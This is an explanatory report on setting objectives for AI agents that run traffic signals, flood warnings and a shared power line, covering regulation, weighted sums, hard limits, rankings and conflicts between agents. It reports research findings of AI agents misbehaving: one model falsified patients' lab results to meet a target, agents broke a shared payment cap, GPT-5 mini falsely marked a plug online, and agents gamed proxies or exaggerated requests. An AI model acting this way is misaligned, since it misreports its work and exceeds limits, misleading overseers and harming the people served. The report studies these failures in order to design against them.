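Electricity regulators control objectives more tightly than most road authorities do. In 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, the US Congress made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid mandatory. An independent non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts the standards with the industry's engineers. A federal commission approves them or sends them back, and it can order the drafters to address a problem, but it does not write the standards itself. Grid companies can cut costs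 as much as they like within the standards. State regulators oversee most local power lines, so the district's feeder agent would probably have different duties from an agent on the transmission network.

With public warnings, the government usually owns the service and leaves individual decisions to experts. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, is a government body, but its forecasters decide whether to issue a yellow, amber or red warning by weighing how likely the weather is against how much harm it could do. The threshold they use is an objective, because raising it means fewer false alarms but more missed storms. If an AI agent began drafting the warnings, the Met Office would need to choose that threshold openly instead of accepting whatever balance the software had learned from past forecasts.

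Private logistics firms can have public duties that they did not choose. Royal Mail, a private company, must deliver letters to every address in the United Kingdom at a uniform price, and the regulator Ofcom enforces delivery targets. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the company £21 million after only 77% of first-class letters arrived on time, against a target of 93%. Royal Mail can choose its own routing software and commercial goals, but a routing agent that aimed only at the lowest cost per item would tend to leave remote farms until last, and the company would still be liable for the late letters.

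### Four answers to who should decide

*Elected bodies and regulators.* *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats city AI as infrastructure and argues that handing decisions about it to private firms, or restricting them to professionals, erodes democratic legitimacy. Traffic signals are a good example. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, imagines a school junction at 8:30 a.m., with a queue of cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist and pupils waiting to cross. Measurements cannot settle who should go first, because the answer depends on what kind of city people want. If an elected council decides, voters can at least remove it for choosing badly.

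The most local elected body may have no say in how traffic signals operate. The City of Sydney's council, for example, cannot change them. According to Better Streets, its lord mayor asked the state almost seven years ago to extend the shorter cycles across the inner city, and the state has not done so. The state government is also elected, but hardly anyone chooses it on the basis of signal timings.

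Supporters can reply that legislators can control priorities without choosing signal timings, by setting a ranking and a few limits in law and leaving the rest to the operator. Bicycle NSW wants the state to turn its road space policy into legislation, and Walk Sydney and Better Streets also propose maximum waiting times at pedestrian signals.

*Expert operators.* Engineers would warn that a simple limit on waiting can have unexpected effects. Traffic loses some time whenever the lights change. In an example from UNSW's *Pedestrians should get the green light on traffic signal prioritisation* (2021), traffic loses ten seconds of movement in each cycle, so shorter cycles waste more of every hour. On that figure, Sydney's change from 110 to 90 seconds would lose traffic about 73 more seconds an hour. Signal programming also involves far too much detail for a legislature to handle. One team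 in New South Wales manages the programming of about 4,600 signals, according to its director's presentation for Transport for NSW.

But engineers can know the drawbacks of a change without knowing whether it is worthwhile. Sydney's pedestrians had their longest wait cut by up to 20 seconds in return for that lost time, and engineers are not trained to judge whether this is a good trade. They can refer such questions to more senior decision-makers, and the procedure in New South Wales requires this when staff cannot reconcile the priorities of different road users. But staff must first recognise the conflict, which may look like a routine change to a timer.

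Residents who use a street every day know things that no detector records, such as which crossing a blind neighbour avoids. They also live with the results of the objectives chosen. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) argues that participation has to give people authority and resources instead of just asking for their opinions. It also argues that neither openness nor collecting data from residents is enough to make a city's AI legitimate.

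The main objection concerns who counts as affected. If the residents of Mill Road could set its signals, they would be tempted to send traffic down River Road. Shift workers and parents of small children would probably miss the meeting where residents made that decision. A city can reduce the problem by consulting on rules for types of street instead of single streets. A resident who wants less traffic at home would then have to accept the same rule on similar streets elsewhere. Christchurch City Council in New Zealand has proposed ranking road users in this way, with buses first on core bus routes and pedestrians first in areas where many people walk. Residents can also have the right to force a review of a decision, but not to make it.

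Markets can set objectives through prices. Prices let people act on information that no planner has, so no official has to judge whose need is greater. If the district's electric-car charging company raises its price at six in the evening, a driver who can wait until midnight will do so, and a nurse leaving for a night shift can pay to charge at once.

Pricing works less well when people differ greatly in what they can afford, and it hardly works at all for pedestrians. The company collecting the money may also shape the service around its income. IBTimes Australia's *Rozelle Interchange Issues* reports that a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry found a financial model had driven design decisions on a large Sydney motorway junction, adding to the expected value of the toll road it served. A regulator could supervise prices, as a review of the state's tolls recommended, according to the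 trucking magazine Owner Driver. But the regulator would have to decide what a fair price is, which is itself a public decision. Prices are a poor way to allocate green lights, but they seem a reasonable way to allocate the district's 40 public chargers once the city has reserved some for people who cannot wait.

### Getting the decision carried out

Whoever sets the objectives relies on somebody else to carry them out, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may not do what the principal wants. In this older sense, an agent can be a person or a company as well as software. The invented district has a chain of these relationships: residents rely on the council, the council on its traffic department, the department on the vendor, and the vendor on the software.

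Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents raise the same problem, but that the usual remedies may work poorly on them. The first remedy is incentives. A bonus can bring a manager's interests closer to the owner's, but software does not want money. Designing it to value its own resources would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was supposed to remove. AI agents also often fail because they cannot do an unfamiliar task, which a reward for effort would not fix.

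The second remedy is monitoring, but AI agents can act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Relying on people to check a system also makes little sense when the owner bought it because it outperforms people. Other AI agents could do the checking, but Kolt warns that they are open to the same failures and could encourage too much trust. The last remedy is enforcement, but fines and prison do not deter software, and shutting an agent down can be very expensive once an important service depends on it.

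Kolt's argument is convincing for the relationship between the vendor and its software, but much weaker for the one between the city and the vendor. A signal vendor cares about money, so the city can withhold payment when waits at crossings exceed the agreed limit, just as Ofcom can fine Royal Mail. Kolt's own proposals include liability for harm. The city also doesn't need to follow every decision the signal agent makes. A weekly table of how long each group waited at each junction would reveal most unfair patterns, and software can keep more complete records than a person would. Shutting the agent down is the hardest part, and it requires having something ready to take over.

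Kolt also asks whose interests an AI agent should serve when many people depend on it, and leaves the question open. The article compares such an agent to a trustee who looks after money for several people. The law can require the trustee to treat them impartially. A traffic signal agent is in a similar position, except that the people waiting at its lights did not appoint it.

### Signing, publishing and changing an objective

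The council should approve the district signal agent's ranking of road users and its hard limits, which are conditions the agent may never break, such as a maximum wait to cross. The city traffic manager then signs the agent's full written objective, including its weights and the data it uses. The vendor signs a statement that the installed version follows that document. For agents that belong to someone else, such as the cold store's, the owner signs the objective, and the city or utility signs only the conditions it has the power to impose.

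The city should publish the objective in plain language, along with the software version and which groups of people its sensors count or miss. It can record its priorities in a Network Operation Plan, which covers how a road network should operate and which users come first. *Guide to Traffic Management Part 4*, from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, describes these plans. The city should also publish waiting times for each group, because the overall average can improve while pedestrians wait longer. It should keep passwords and network details secret.

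Anyone who uses the streets, including people who live elsewhere, should be able to challenge an objective, as should the owner of any agent the objective affects. The traffic manager should reply in writing by a fixed date. If the reply does not satisfy the challenger, the case should go to a reviewer outside the traffic department who can send the objective back to the council. In London, Transport for London (TfL) runs the signals, but the boroughs are responsible for 95% of the roads, according to TfL, so a borough should also be able to challenge a setting on one of its own streets.

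The approval a change needs should depend on its effect on people, whatever name the vendor gives it. The invented city could use these rules:

| Change | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or hard limit | Longest wait to cross rises from 80 to 100 seconds | Council vote after public notice |
| Weights or data | Cameras start counting cyclists | Traffic manager signs and publishes the reason |
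| New software or model version | Version 3.2 becomes 3.3 | Traffic manager signs after a comparison of each group's waits; council votes if any group's average rises by more than 5% |
| Automatic tuning | Green time moves within its approved range | None for each adjustment; council votes if any group's average rises by more than 5% |
| Emergency setting | Extra green time on the route out of a flooded area | Duty officer; expires after 24 hours unless the traffic manager renews it |

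The 5% threshold is a choice for the council, since a lower one catches more changes but produces more paperwork. Each update should be compared with the last version the council approved, not with the version just before it. Otherwise, eight updates that each lengthened pedestrians' waits by 4% would all pass, even though together they would lengthen waits by 37%.

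## Turning public goals into instructions for agents

An agent can only act on a goal it can calculate, so a council's policy of fair road use is not enough for it to choose between traffic signal settings. Someone must first decide which quantities to measure and how to combine them. People who agree on the policy can still disagree about these decisions, which can change what the agent does.

### Vehicles or people

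In the invented district, 30 cars carrying 36 people are approaching a junction on Mill Road. A bus carrying 40 people is on the side road, and 20 pedestrians are waiting to cross Mill Road, so 60 people need the side road's green light. Either they or the people in the cars must wait 20 seconds.

| | Cost of holding the main road | Cost of holding the side road | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
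| Counting vehicles | 30 × 20 = 600 vehicle-seconds | 1 × 20 = 20 vehicle-seconds | Hold the side road |
| Counting people | 36 × 20 = 720 person-seconds | 60 × 20 = 1,200 person-seconds | Hold the main road |

Both rows fit the objective in the city's register, "cut average waiting time", and they lead to opposite decisions.

Counting people takes better data. Suppose the sensors report a bus but not how many people are on it, and the software assumes 1.2, the average for a car. The calculated delay from holding the side road falls to 424 person-seconds, and the bus waits after all. Until recently, most of London's signals relied on magnetic detectors under the road that sense only motor vehicles, according to Highways News' *Next generation traffic signal technology used on London streets*. TfL has since replaced the old control system and is installing more cameras that can tell people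 walking from those cycling or using wheelchairs.

If a city always gave buses priority, it wouldn't need to count passengers, but an empty bus would stop 36 people. *OCC-MP* (2024) describes a compromise based on max-pressure control, in which a signal compares the queue on each approach with the queue on the road ahead and favours the movements with the biggest difference. OCC-MP also multiplies each approach's figure by the average number of people per vehicle. It still worked well when the buses' passenger counts contained errors. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) points out that, unlike fixed bus priority, this method can favour a badly congested road over a bus. The district's simpler count can too. With only 10 people on the bus, the side road's total would drop to 600 person-seconds and the cars would go first.

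### Weighted sums

The junction example adds up a single quantity, but most agents have to balance several. The usual method is a weighted sum: multiply each quantity by a weight that reflects its importance, add the results and choose the action with the lowest total. In symbols, the agent looks for the action a with the lowest

J(a) = w₁c₁(a) + w₂c₂(a) + … + wₙcₙ(a),

where each c is an amount of something unwanted, such as seconds of delay, and each w is its weight.

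Engineers plan signal timings this way with a program called TRANSYT. The software tries to minimise an index that puts a price on stops and delays, according to TRL's *TRANSYT Main Features*, a page from the British company that sells the program. According to TRL's *current values of stops and delays*, the default prices date from 2003. The updated 2012 prices are £2.00 per 100 stops and £14.61 per hour of delay to one passenger car unit, a measure that counts a large vehicle as more than one car because it takes up more road. One stop therefore costs 2 pence, the same as about five seconds of delay. An engineer who uses these prices is telling the software to delay one car by up to five seconds if that saves another from stopping, perhaps without having thought about it.

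The weakness of a weighted sum is that enough small benefits can outweigh one large harm. Suppose one pedestrian is waiting to cross Mill Road, and another 36 people arrive in cars every 20 seconds. Keeping the pedestrian waiting for another 20 seconds adds 20 person-seconds of delay, while stopping the cars adds 720. The comparison is the same however long the pedestrian has already waited, so the pedestrian never gets a green light. Designers can reduce this problem by squaring each person's wait, which gives long waits much more weight, but the pedestrian in this example would still wait about six minutes.

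### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out such outcomes however good the total looks. The agent still minimises the weighted sum, but it may choose only among actions that keep every limited quantity within bounds:

minimise J(a), subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i.

Here g is the quantity being limited and b is its upper limit. If the limit on any pedestrian's wait is 80 seconds, the pedestrian at Mill Road will cross within that time. But whenever Mill Road is busy, the wait will be close to the limit, because stopping the cars any sooner raises the total. The council should therefore choose a limit it would accept as an everyday wait.

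Limits can also conflict. Suppose River Road has a railway crossing, and another limit forbids queues from reaching the tracks. On a bad evening, the only way to clear the queue may be to keep pedestrians waiting for 95 seconds, which leaves the agent with no permitted action. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main electricity market, faces the same problem when its software calculates how much each power station should produce. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) explains that conflicting limits would prevent the software from finding any solution, which is unacceptable on a live grid. AEMO therefore assigns a penalty to breaking each limit, so that the software can find the next-best solution.

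Some limits are easier to enforce than others. The district's signal agent cannot request a green light shorter than 7 seconds or longer than 60, but an agent built on a language model may receive its limits only as words in its instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models would respect such limits when breaking them helped to meet a performance target. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described the changes as data quality corrections.

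Across all the scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When the researchers later had the models evaluate their own violations, the models usually classified them as unethical. These were stress tests, some with deliberate loopholes, so the rates do not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Upgrading to a newer model does not reliably lower the rate, which rose in four of nine product families and fell in five.

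Li and colleagues recommend training agents to exclude any option that breaks a limit, rather than treat the breach as a penalty to weigh against a reward. In the district's cold store, the distributor could also build the −18 °C limit into the refrigeration controller, where the language model cannot reinterpret it.

A limit that covers several agents needs a shared running total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company whose service agents could each pay a customer compensation up to their own limit, with a $40 quarterly cap on the total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though individual payments could all be within the agents' own limits. They could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform. After a repair to the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs broke the cap. The district's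 power line needs the same kind of total, though this doesn't settle how the agents should divide its capacity.

Hard limits also cover only the harms somebody thought of. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that adding constraints merely moves the difficulty from designing a good reward to choosing the right constraints.

### Strict rankings

With a strict ranking, people decide in advance which goal gives way. The agent finds the actions that do best on the most important goal, keeps those that also do best on the next goal, and continues down the list. If A is the set of possible actions, then

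A₁ = the actions in A with the lowest c₁,

A₂ = the actions in A₁ with the lowest c₂,

and so on. Lower goals only break ties, and exact ties are rare, so a lower goal may never affect anything. If the top goal is to minimise the risk of a crash, the safest junction may be one where every light stays red, and the agent will never get as far as considering delay.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids this by setting an acceptable level of risk for each goal. The agent minimises only the excess above that level, e = max(q − γ, 0), where q is the risk and γ is the acceptable level. Suppose the council accepts up to 0.10 expected injuries a year at a junction and has three signal plans to choose from.

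| Plan | Expected injuries a year | Excess over 0.10 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0 | 40 seconds |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 25 seconds |
| C | 0.13 | 0.03 | 15 seconds |

A ranking without thresholds would put plan A first. With the threshold, A and B tie on safety, so the choice goes to B, which causes less delay. Plan C is the quickest but is rejected because it falls below the safety threshold.

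Thresholds also help when an agent cannot meet every goal, because it can choose the option that exceeds them by the least instead of finding no solution. If keeping queues off the railway ranks above the 80-second limit on pedestrian waits, pedestrians will wait 95 seconds on the bad evening and the signals will keep working. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated motorway merge with rules about collisions, braking, following distance and comfort.

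Strict rankings of goals are awkward for reinforcement learning, which normally uses a single reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that there is generally no straightforward way to combine ranked goals into one reward without sometimes rewarding the agent for putting a less important goal first. It proposes training methods that accept several rewards, ranked by importance.

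AEMO approximates a strict ranking by using very unequal weights. In its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), cutting off customers has a weight of 150. The five standby services that correct a fall in the grid's frequency have weights totalling 37. Four times 37 is 148, so the software will give up all five services at four generating units before it cuts anyone off. At five units the total would be 185, and the software could cut off customers first.

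This kind of reversal has already happened elsewhere in the schedule. A rule that holds a generator at its current output had a weight of 360 and was overridden by two conflicting rules with weights of 440 and 70, which add up to 510. AEMO has since raised the first weight to 1,160 to prevent this, but the other two are now 1,155 and 370, which add up to 1,525. Whether the rule can be overridden again therefore depends on how many megawatts each breach involves. Anyone who builds a ranking out of weights should check their sums as well as the individual weights.

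A ranking also needs a default for when the options tie, such as at an empty junction. At some London crossings, TfL made green for pedestrians the default, so the lights change only when a vehicle needs to pass. Each day, pedestrians at the average crossing got an extra 56 minutes of green and waited 1.3 hours less in total, with almost no effect on traffic.

The district's signal agent could combine all of these methods:

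1. Keep queues off the railway crossing.
2. Keep every pedestrian's wait to 80 seconds or less.
3. Minimise the total seconds that people spend waiting, plus five seconds for every vehicle that stops.
4. If settings tie, show green to pedestrians.

The green-time range of 7 to 60 seconds can stay a hard limit because the agent can always obey it. The 80-second wait is no longer strictly a hard limit, since the agent may exceed it to protect the railway crossing. The city should say so when it publishes the objective.

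### When to issue a warning

The district's flood-warning agent needs to know how likely a flood must be before it drafts a warning. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, such as closing roads and moving people, and let L be the loss that the warning would avoid if the flood came. If the probability of a flood is p, staying silent costs p × L on average. Warning is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or

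p > C / L.

If acting costs 1 million and the avoidable loss is 20 million, the agent should warn whenever the probability is above 5%.

Warnings issued at just over 5% would be false alarms about 19 times out of 20, and people might stop responding to them. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models this "cry wolf" effect over 1,000 simulated years and evaluates a flood-warning system by its total losses, including the cost of acting on warnings, as well as by its forecast accuracy. If the city adds 3 million for disruption and lost trust, a false alarm costs 4 million and the threshold rises to 4/20, or 20%.

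That calculation counts the 4 million cost for every warning, including correct ones. If a false alarm costs 4 million but a correct warning costs nothing, the threshold changes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives it as c_f / (c_f + c_m), where c_f is the cost of a false alarm and c_m is the cost of a missed flood. Here it is 4/24, or about 17%. An 18% forecast would trigger a warning under this calculation but not the previous one, so the written objective has to specify when each cost applies. The paper's own thresholds are 50% for a moderate event, 25% for a severe one and 20% for an extreme one, which treat a miss as one, three and four times as costly as a false alarm.

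All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that the cost-loss rule applies to a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. If floods followed only 8% of the district agent's 20% forecasts, each warning at that level would cost 4 million and avoid an average loss of 1.6 million.

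### A trade-off in simulated power cuts

The balance between goals can also shift when software rewrites an agent's instructions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, ran nine language models through 810 simulated home power outages. The agents had four hours' notice, one hour's notice or none. They could charge an electric car beforehand, draw on its battery during the outage and restore the home's devices afterwards. Half of the runs used a prompt the researchers had written, and the rest used a version that GEPA, an automatic tuning program, had developed on other simulated homes.

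The agents' goal of keeping critical devices running, such as medical equipment and heating, competed with their goal of keeping at least 30% of the car's charge for an evacuation. For six of the nine models, the tuned prompt saved more charge but served less of the critical demand, with the largest drop for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Notice | Critical demand met, original → tuned | Charge left in the car, original → tuned |
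|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 100% → 84% | 38% → 42% |
| One hour | 77% → 55% | 16% → 24% |
| None | 75% → 47% | 7% → 16% |
| Average | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |

On these averages, the trade-off achieved very little. With four hours' notice, the original prompt already left enough charge to evacuate. With no notice, the tuned agent met less than half of the critical demand and still left too little charge, though some individual runs may have exceeded 30%. A ranking with thresholds would have been clearer: reserve 30% if possible, then spend the rest on critical devices. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not specify the score GEPA used for tuning, so it is hard to tell whether a badly chosen weight caused the shift.

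The tuned prompt also included a rule against charging the car while it was powering the home. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept applying this rule after mains power returned, which left the car uncharged. Whoever writes or checks such a rule should make sure it specifies when it applies.

In another run, GPT-5 mini could not reconnect the smart plug for a television. It sent a message that marked the plug as online, then used that status as evidence that the plug was working. Falsely marking a medical device as online could be dangerous, because other software would rely on that status.

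The researchers tested every model on a single home design with one agent, so the experiment did not cover interaction between agents. If 400 homes in the invented district each responded to the same storm warning by charging a car at 7 kW, they would add 2.8 MW of load to the power line.

### Checks that reveal a bad proxy

The plug's online status was a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Operators cannot avoid proxies, because goals such as fairness and safety are hard to measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues show how a sensible proxy can mislead. In their simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway and its entry ramp with human drivers. The real goal is to cut everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed normally means shorter travel times. But when the researchers trained the cars to raise average speed, one stopped on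 the ramp, which kept the motorway clear, and travel times rose sharply.

In a hypothetical example, 18 cars travel at 100 km/h while two are stuck on the ramp, for an average speed of 90 km/h. If letting the two cars in slows all 20 to 70 km/h, an agent scored on average speed gets a higher score by leaving them on the ramp.

A proxy's good record under the old controller is therefore weak evidence. Operators can test the proxy by comparing it with the real goal before and after training. If the proxy keeps improving while the real goal stalls or gets worse, the agent is exploiting the gap between them. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised agents for straying too far from the situations that an existing controller produced, which improved the real outcome in all their test environments.

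*The measurement should be one that the agent cannot change.* For the smart plug, this could be a meter that shows whether current is flowing. For traffic signals, the city could time sample journeys on foot, by bus and by car. Somebody still has to choose the real goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar motorway simulation, but its real goal includes gentle acceleration as well as short travel times.

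Engineers can find gaps between a public goal and an agent's instructions by reading the definitions, trying extreme cases and looking for the easiest way to get a good score. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) describes a signal agent that counts every traveller equally, whether in a car, a bus or a tram. But it counts people as delayed only when their vehicle is moving at less than 0.02 km/h, so a full bus moving at walking pace adds nothing to the total. The paper acknowledges that this count is a proxy and not a direct measure of delay.

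The city could recalculate a week of signal decisions, counting people instead of vehicles. If many of the decisions reverse, as at the Mill Road junction, the choice of count is a policy question for whoever approves the objective. The city should also look at the longest waits.

Operators can check a flood warning system by grouping its past forecasts by stated probability and counting how many floods followed. If about 20 floods followed every 100 forecasts of 20%, the probabilities are sound at that level, and any remaining disagreement is about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. This check is more reliable than comparing the number of misses with the number of false alarms. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains that even a perfectly calibrated system that warns when the probability exceeds 50% can produce more misses than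 false alarms if the event is uncommon.

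## Resolving conflicts between agents

The utility can see from a running total that the district's power line is full, but the total doesn't determine which agent should draw less. Agents can conflict even when their objectives are good. The bus depot's agent should charge the buses and the cold store's agent should keep the food frozen, but on a cold evening the line can't fully supply both of them and the car chargers. The owners need to agree on a rule beforehand, because the conflict will come at six in the evening and the agents will act within seconds.

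### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are between actions that cannot both happen. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a single garage. An electric car's battery manager restricts charging to make the battery last longer, while the smart charger tries to deliver as much power as possible when the price is low.

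Other conflicts arise when each agent's action would be fine alone but together they exceed what a road or power line can carry. Agents can also hold contradictory information. The city's flood-warning agent may list River Road as closed while the taxi company's map shows it as open, so the taxis head for a road that traffic signals are being used to clear.

A remedy that works for one kind of conflict can be useless for another. Agents can divide 2 megawatts between them, but a compromise between "climb" and "descend" leaves an aircraft at the same altitude. An auction cannot establish whether River Road is flooded. It therefore helps to identify the cause of a conflict. The taxis and the signals appear to be competing for a road, but giving them the same map would end the conflict.

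### Five rules for sharing 2 megawatts

In this hypothetical example, homes and shops are using 6 MW of the power line's 8 MW capacity one evening, which leaves 2 MW. The bus depot requests 1.5 MW, the car chargers 1 MW and the cold store 0.5 MW, for a total of 3 MW. The home batteries are full and idle.

The simplest rule is a fixed priority. The utility ranks the bus depot first, the cold store second and the car chargers last. The line's controller gives the depot everything it requests, then supplies the cold store from what remains, and offers the chargers anything left over. The depot gets 1.5 MW, the cold store 0.5 MW and the chargers nothing.

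A ranking is quick to apply and easy to check, but the claimant at the bottom may go without power every cold evening. The utility can reduce this problem by reserving a minimum for each claimant, or by moving claimants up the list the longer they wait. It should also use a single list. If separate contracts put the depot ahead of the chargers, the chargers ahead of the cold store and the cold store ahead of the depot, the utility cannot use them to decide which of the three comes first.

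A central arbiter is a person or program that receives all the agents' requests before any of them takes effect. It rejects any combination that would break a hard limit, chooses the best of the rest and sends each agent its allowance. It can do better than a ranking if it has information about why each agent needs the power.

For example, the depot needs 6 megawatt-hours before the buses leave at 5 a.m., and the line will have 4 MW to spare after 10 p.m. The fixed priority fully charges the buses by 10 p.m., seven hours before they leave, while drivers at the public chargers get nothing. An arbiter with the bus timetable could give the depot 0.5 MW from 6 p.m. until 10 p.m. and 1.5 MW after that. The buses would be charged by about 12:40 a.m., and the cars and the cold store would get all the power requested for them.

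But the bus company has to share its timetable, and competing companies may refuse to share that sort of information. All the owners also have to accept the arbiter's decisions, which is feasible when they have agreed to common rules but not in an open environment. If the arbiter breaks down, every agent is left waiting, so the agents need a default share to use if no answer arrives within, say, ten seconds.

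Proportional sharing cuts every request by the same fraction. If C is the spare capacity and d is the amount each agent requests, agent i receives

xᵢ = C × dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Here everyone gets two thirds of their request: 1.0 MW for the buses, 0.67 MW for the cars and 0.33 MW for the cold store. Part of a request can be worthless, even when the split looks fair. If the cold store's compressors need 0.4 MW to start, 0.33 MW won't keep the food cold. The rule also relies on honest requests.

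In an auction, each agent states how much power it would buy and at what price, and the utility fills the highest bids first. If the chargers bid the most and the depot the least, the cars get 1.0 MW, the cold store gets 0.5 MW and the buses get the remaining 0.5 MW. The utility doesn't need to see anyone's timetable, because a company that can wait will bid less.

A company that is short of money will also bid less, though, and the utility can't tell whether that is why a bid is low. The bus company's bid reflects what it earns from fares, which may be much less than the buses are worth to the people who take them to work.

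Negotiation leaves the agents to reach their own agreement. For instance, the charging company might pay the depot to wait until ten. In *B2G-Agent*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents to carry messages between a grid operator and the managers of large buildings. When the operator asks for a change in demand, the agents turn the request into an instruction that suits the building. The manager can accept it, modify it, reject it or ask for clarification. The agents then calculate how the reply would affect the grid.

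On 200 synthetic tasks, the three cooperating agents succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 38% for a single agent. The three agents still failed at almost a third of the tasks, so an operator that relied on such a system would need another rule for when the agents' talks fail. The tool handles only the exchange of information and does not control equipment.

| Rule | Buses | Cars | Cold store | What it needs to know | Likely speed |
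|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | 1.5 MW | 0 | 0.5 MW | The ranking and the requests | Milliseconds |
| Central arbiter, until 10 p.m. | 0.5 MW | 1.0 MW | 0.5 MW | Requests, deadlines and future capacity | Seconds for software, minutes for a person |
| Proportional sharing | 1.0 MW | 0.67 MW | 0.33 MW | Requests and spare capacity | Under a second |
| Auction | 0.5 MW | 1.0 MW | 0.5 MW | Bids and spare capacity | Usually minutes |
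| Negotiation | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree | Each side's own needs and the others' offers | Seconds to days |

The arbiter and the auction produce the same split here, but only the arbiter has checked that the buses will be ready by morning.

### Deadlock

Agents that reserve capacity piece by piece can block each other completely. Suppose the depot has reserved 0.8 MW but needs at least 1.5 MW to start its fast chargers. The charging company has reserved 0.7 MW for its car chargers and is waiting for 1.0 MW. The cold store is using the other 0.5 MW. The depot and the charging company each wait for the other to release its reservation, so 1.5 MW goes unused and the buses and cars remain uncharged.

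This is a deadlock, and computer scientists have known for decades how to prevent it. The utility can refuse partial reservations, so the depot gets 1.5 MW or nothing. It can also make every reservation expire after a minute, but if both agents give up and retry at the same moments, they can block each other all night. Making each agent wait a random time before retrying usually solves this.

Deadlock is one reason to be cautious about letting agents work out their own rules, as Li and colleagues want. They argue that rules written in advance suit systems whose designers planned for the agents to meet, but that agents from unrelated companies will have to adjust their goals, form coalitions and learn what to expect of each other. They imagine driverless cars testing how closely they can follow one another and learning boundaries from a minor collision.

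The paper is right that nobody can write a rule for every encounter. But a city cannot accept even minor collisions as a way for agents to learn, and the paper acknowledges that the agents' rules might never stabilize. It also describes how a car could learn to drive more boldly because others always yield. A sensible compromise would be to fix the hard limits and the tie-breaking rule in advance, and let the agents bargain only within them. The depot and the charging company could then trade megawatts as they liked, provided the total stayed under 2 megawatts.

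### False claims

Proportional sharing rewards exaggeration. If the car chargers request 2.0 MW instead of the 1.0 MW they need, requests total 4.0 MW and each gets half of what it requested. The chargers then receive their full 1.0 MW, while the buses drop from 1.0 to 0.75 MW and the cold store from 0.33 to 0.25 MW.

A reinforcement learning agent that chooses its own requests and is rewarded for each car it charges could learn by trial and error that larger requests work better, without anyone at the charging company planning it. Other agents could learn the same thing. If each one requests the most its equipment can draw, the buses get 1.09 MW, the cars 0.73 MW and the cold store 0.18 MW. The cold store's agent was already requesting its maximum, so it cannot exaggerate, and the cold store loses almost half the power it would get if every agent made honest requests.

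To catch the charging company's exaggeration, the utility has to check the request itself, because an ordinary electricity meter would show only that the chargers received 1.0 MW and used 1.0 MW. The 40 public chargers can draw 50 kilowatts each, so a request for 2.0 MW makes sense only if there is a car at every one. A count of the cars plugged in would show only 20. When there is nothing to count, the utility can wait for an evening with plenty of spare power, grant the full request and measure how much the claimant uses.

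The expected penalty for a false claim has to exceed the gain. Exaggerating gets the chargers an extra 0.33 MW. If an hour of charging is worth €400 per megawatt to the company, the extra power is worth €133 an hour. If the utility checks one request in ten, the fine has to exceed €1,333 for each false hour to make honest requests more profitable on average. The utility also needs to allow for honest forecasting errors, or companies will avoid fines by requesting less than they need.

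Li and colleagues suggest building such a penalty into the agent's own objective. The agent's score becomes J − αH, where J is its original goal, H measures how much it hoards and α sets the size of the penalty. This would suit a company that wants its own agents to share. The utility would instead have to put the fine in the connection agreement and leave the charging company to adjust its agent.

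A different sharing rule can remove the temptation to exaggerate. The utility starts by offering each claimant an equal share, which is 0.67 MW. The cold store needs only 0.5, so the other two split the rest and get 0.75 each. If the chargers now request 2.0 MW, they still get 0.75, so exaggerating gains them nothing, and understating their needs can only hurt them. But equal shares take no account of size, and the bus company could cheat by registering its depot as two customers. Each half would get 0.5 MW, for a total of 1.0. To prevent this, the utility would need to know who owns what, which is another use for the register.

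### What auctions can and can't prevent

In an auction, agents that overstate their needs pay more. Suppose the chargers bid €400 per megawatt-hour, the cold store €250 and the depot €150, and every winner pays the price of the highest bid that isn't fully met. If all three request only what they need, the depot gets a third of its request, so its bid sets the price and the chargers pay €150 for their hour. If the chargers request 2.0 MW instead, they win the whole supply, the cold store's bid raises the price to €250, and they pay €500 for twice as much power as they can use.

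Bidders may still profit from requesting less power than they want. If the depot requests only the 0.5 MW it would have won anyway, every bid is filled and the price falls to zero. The depot gets the same power and saves €75.

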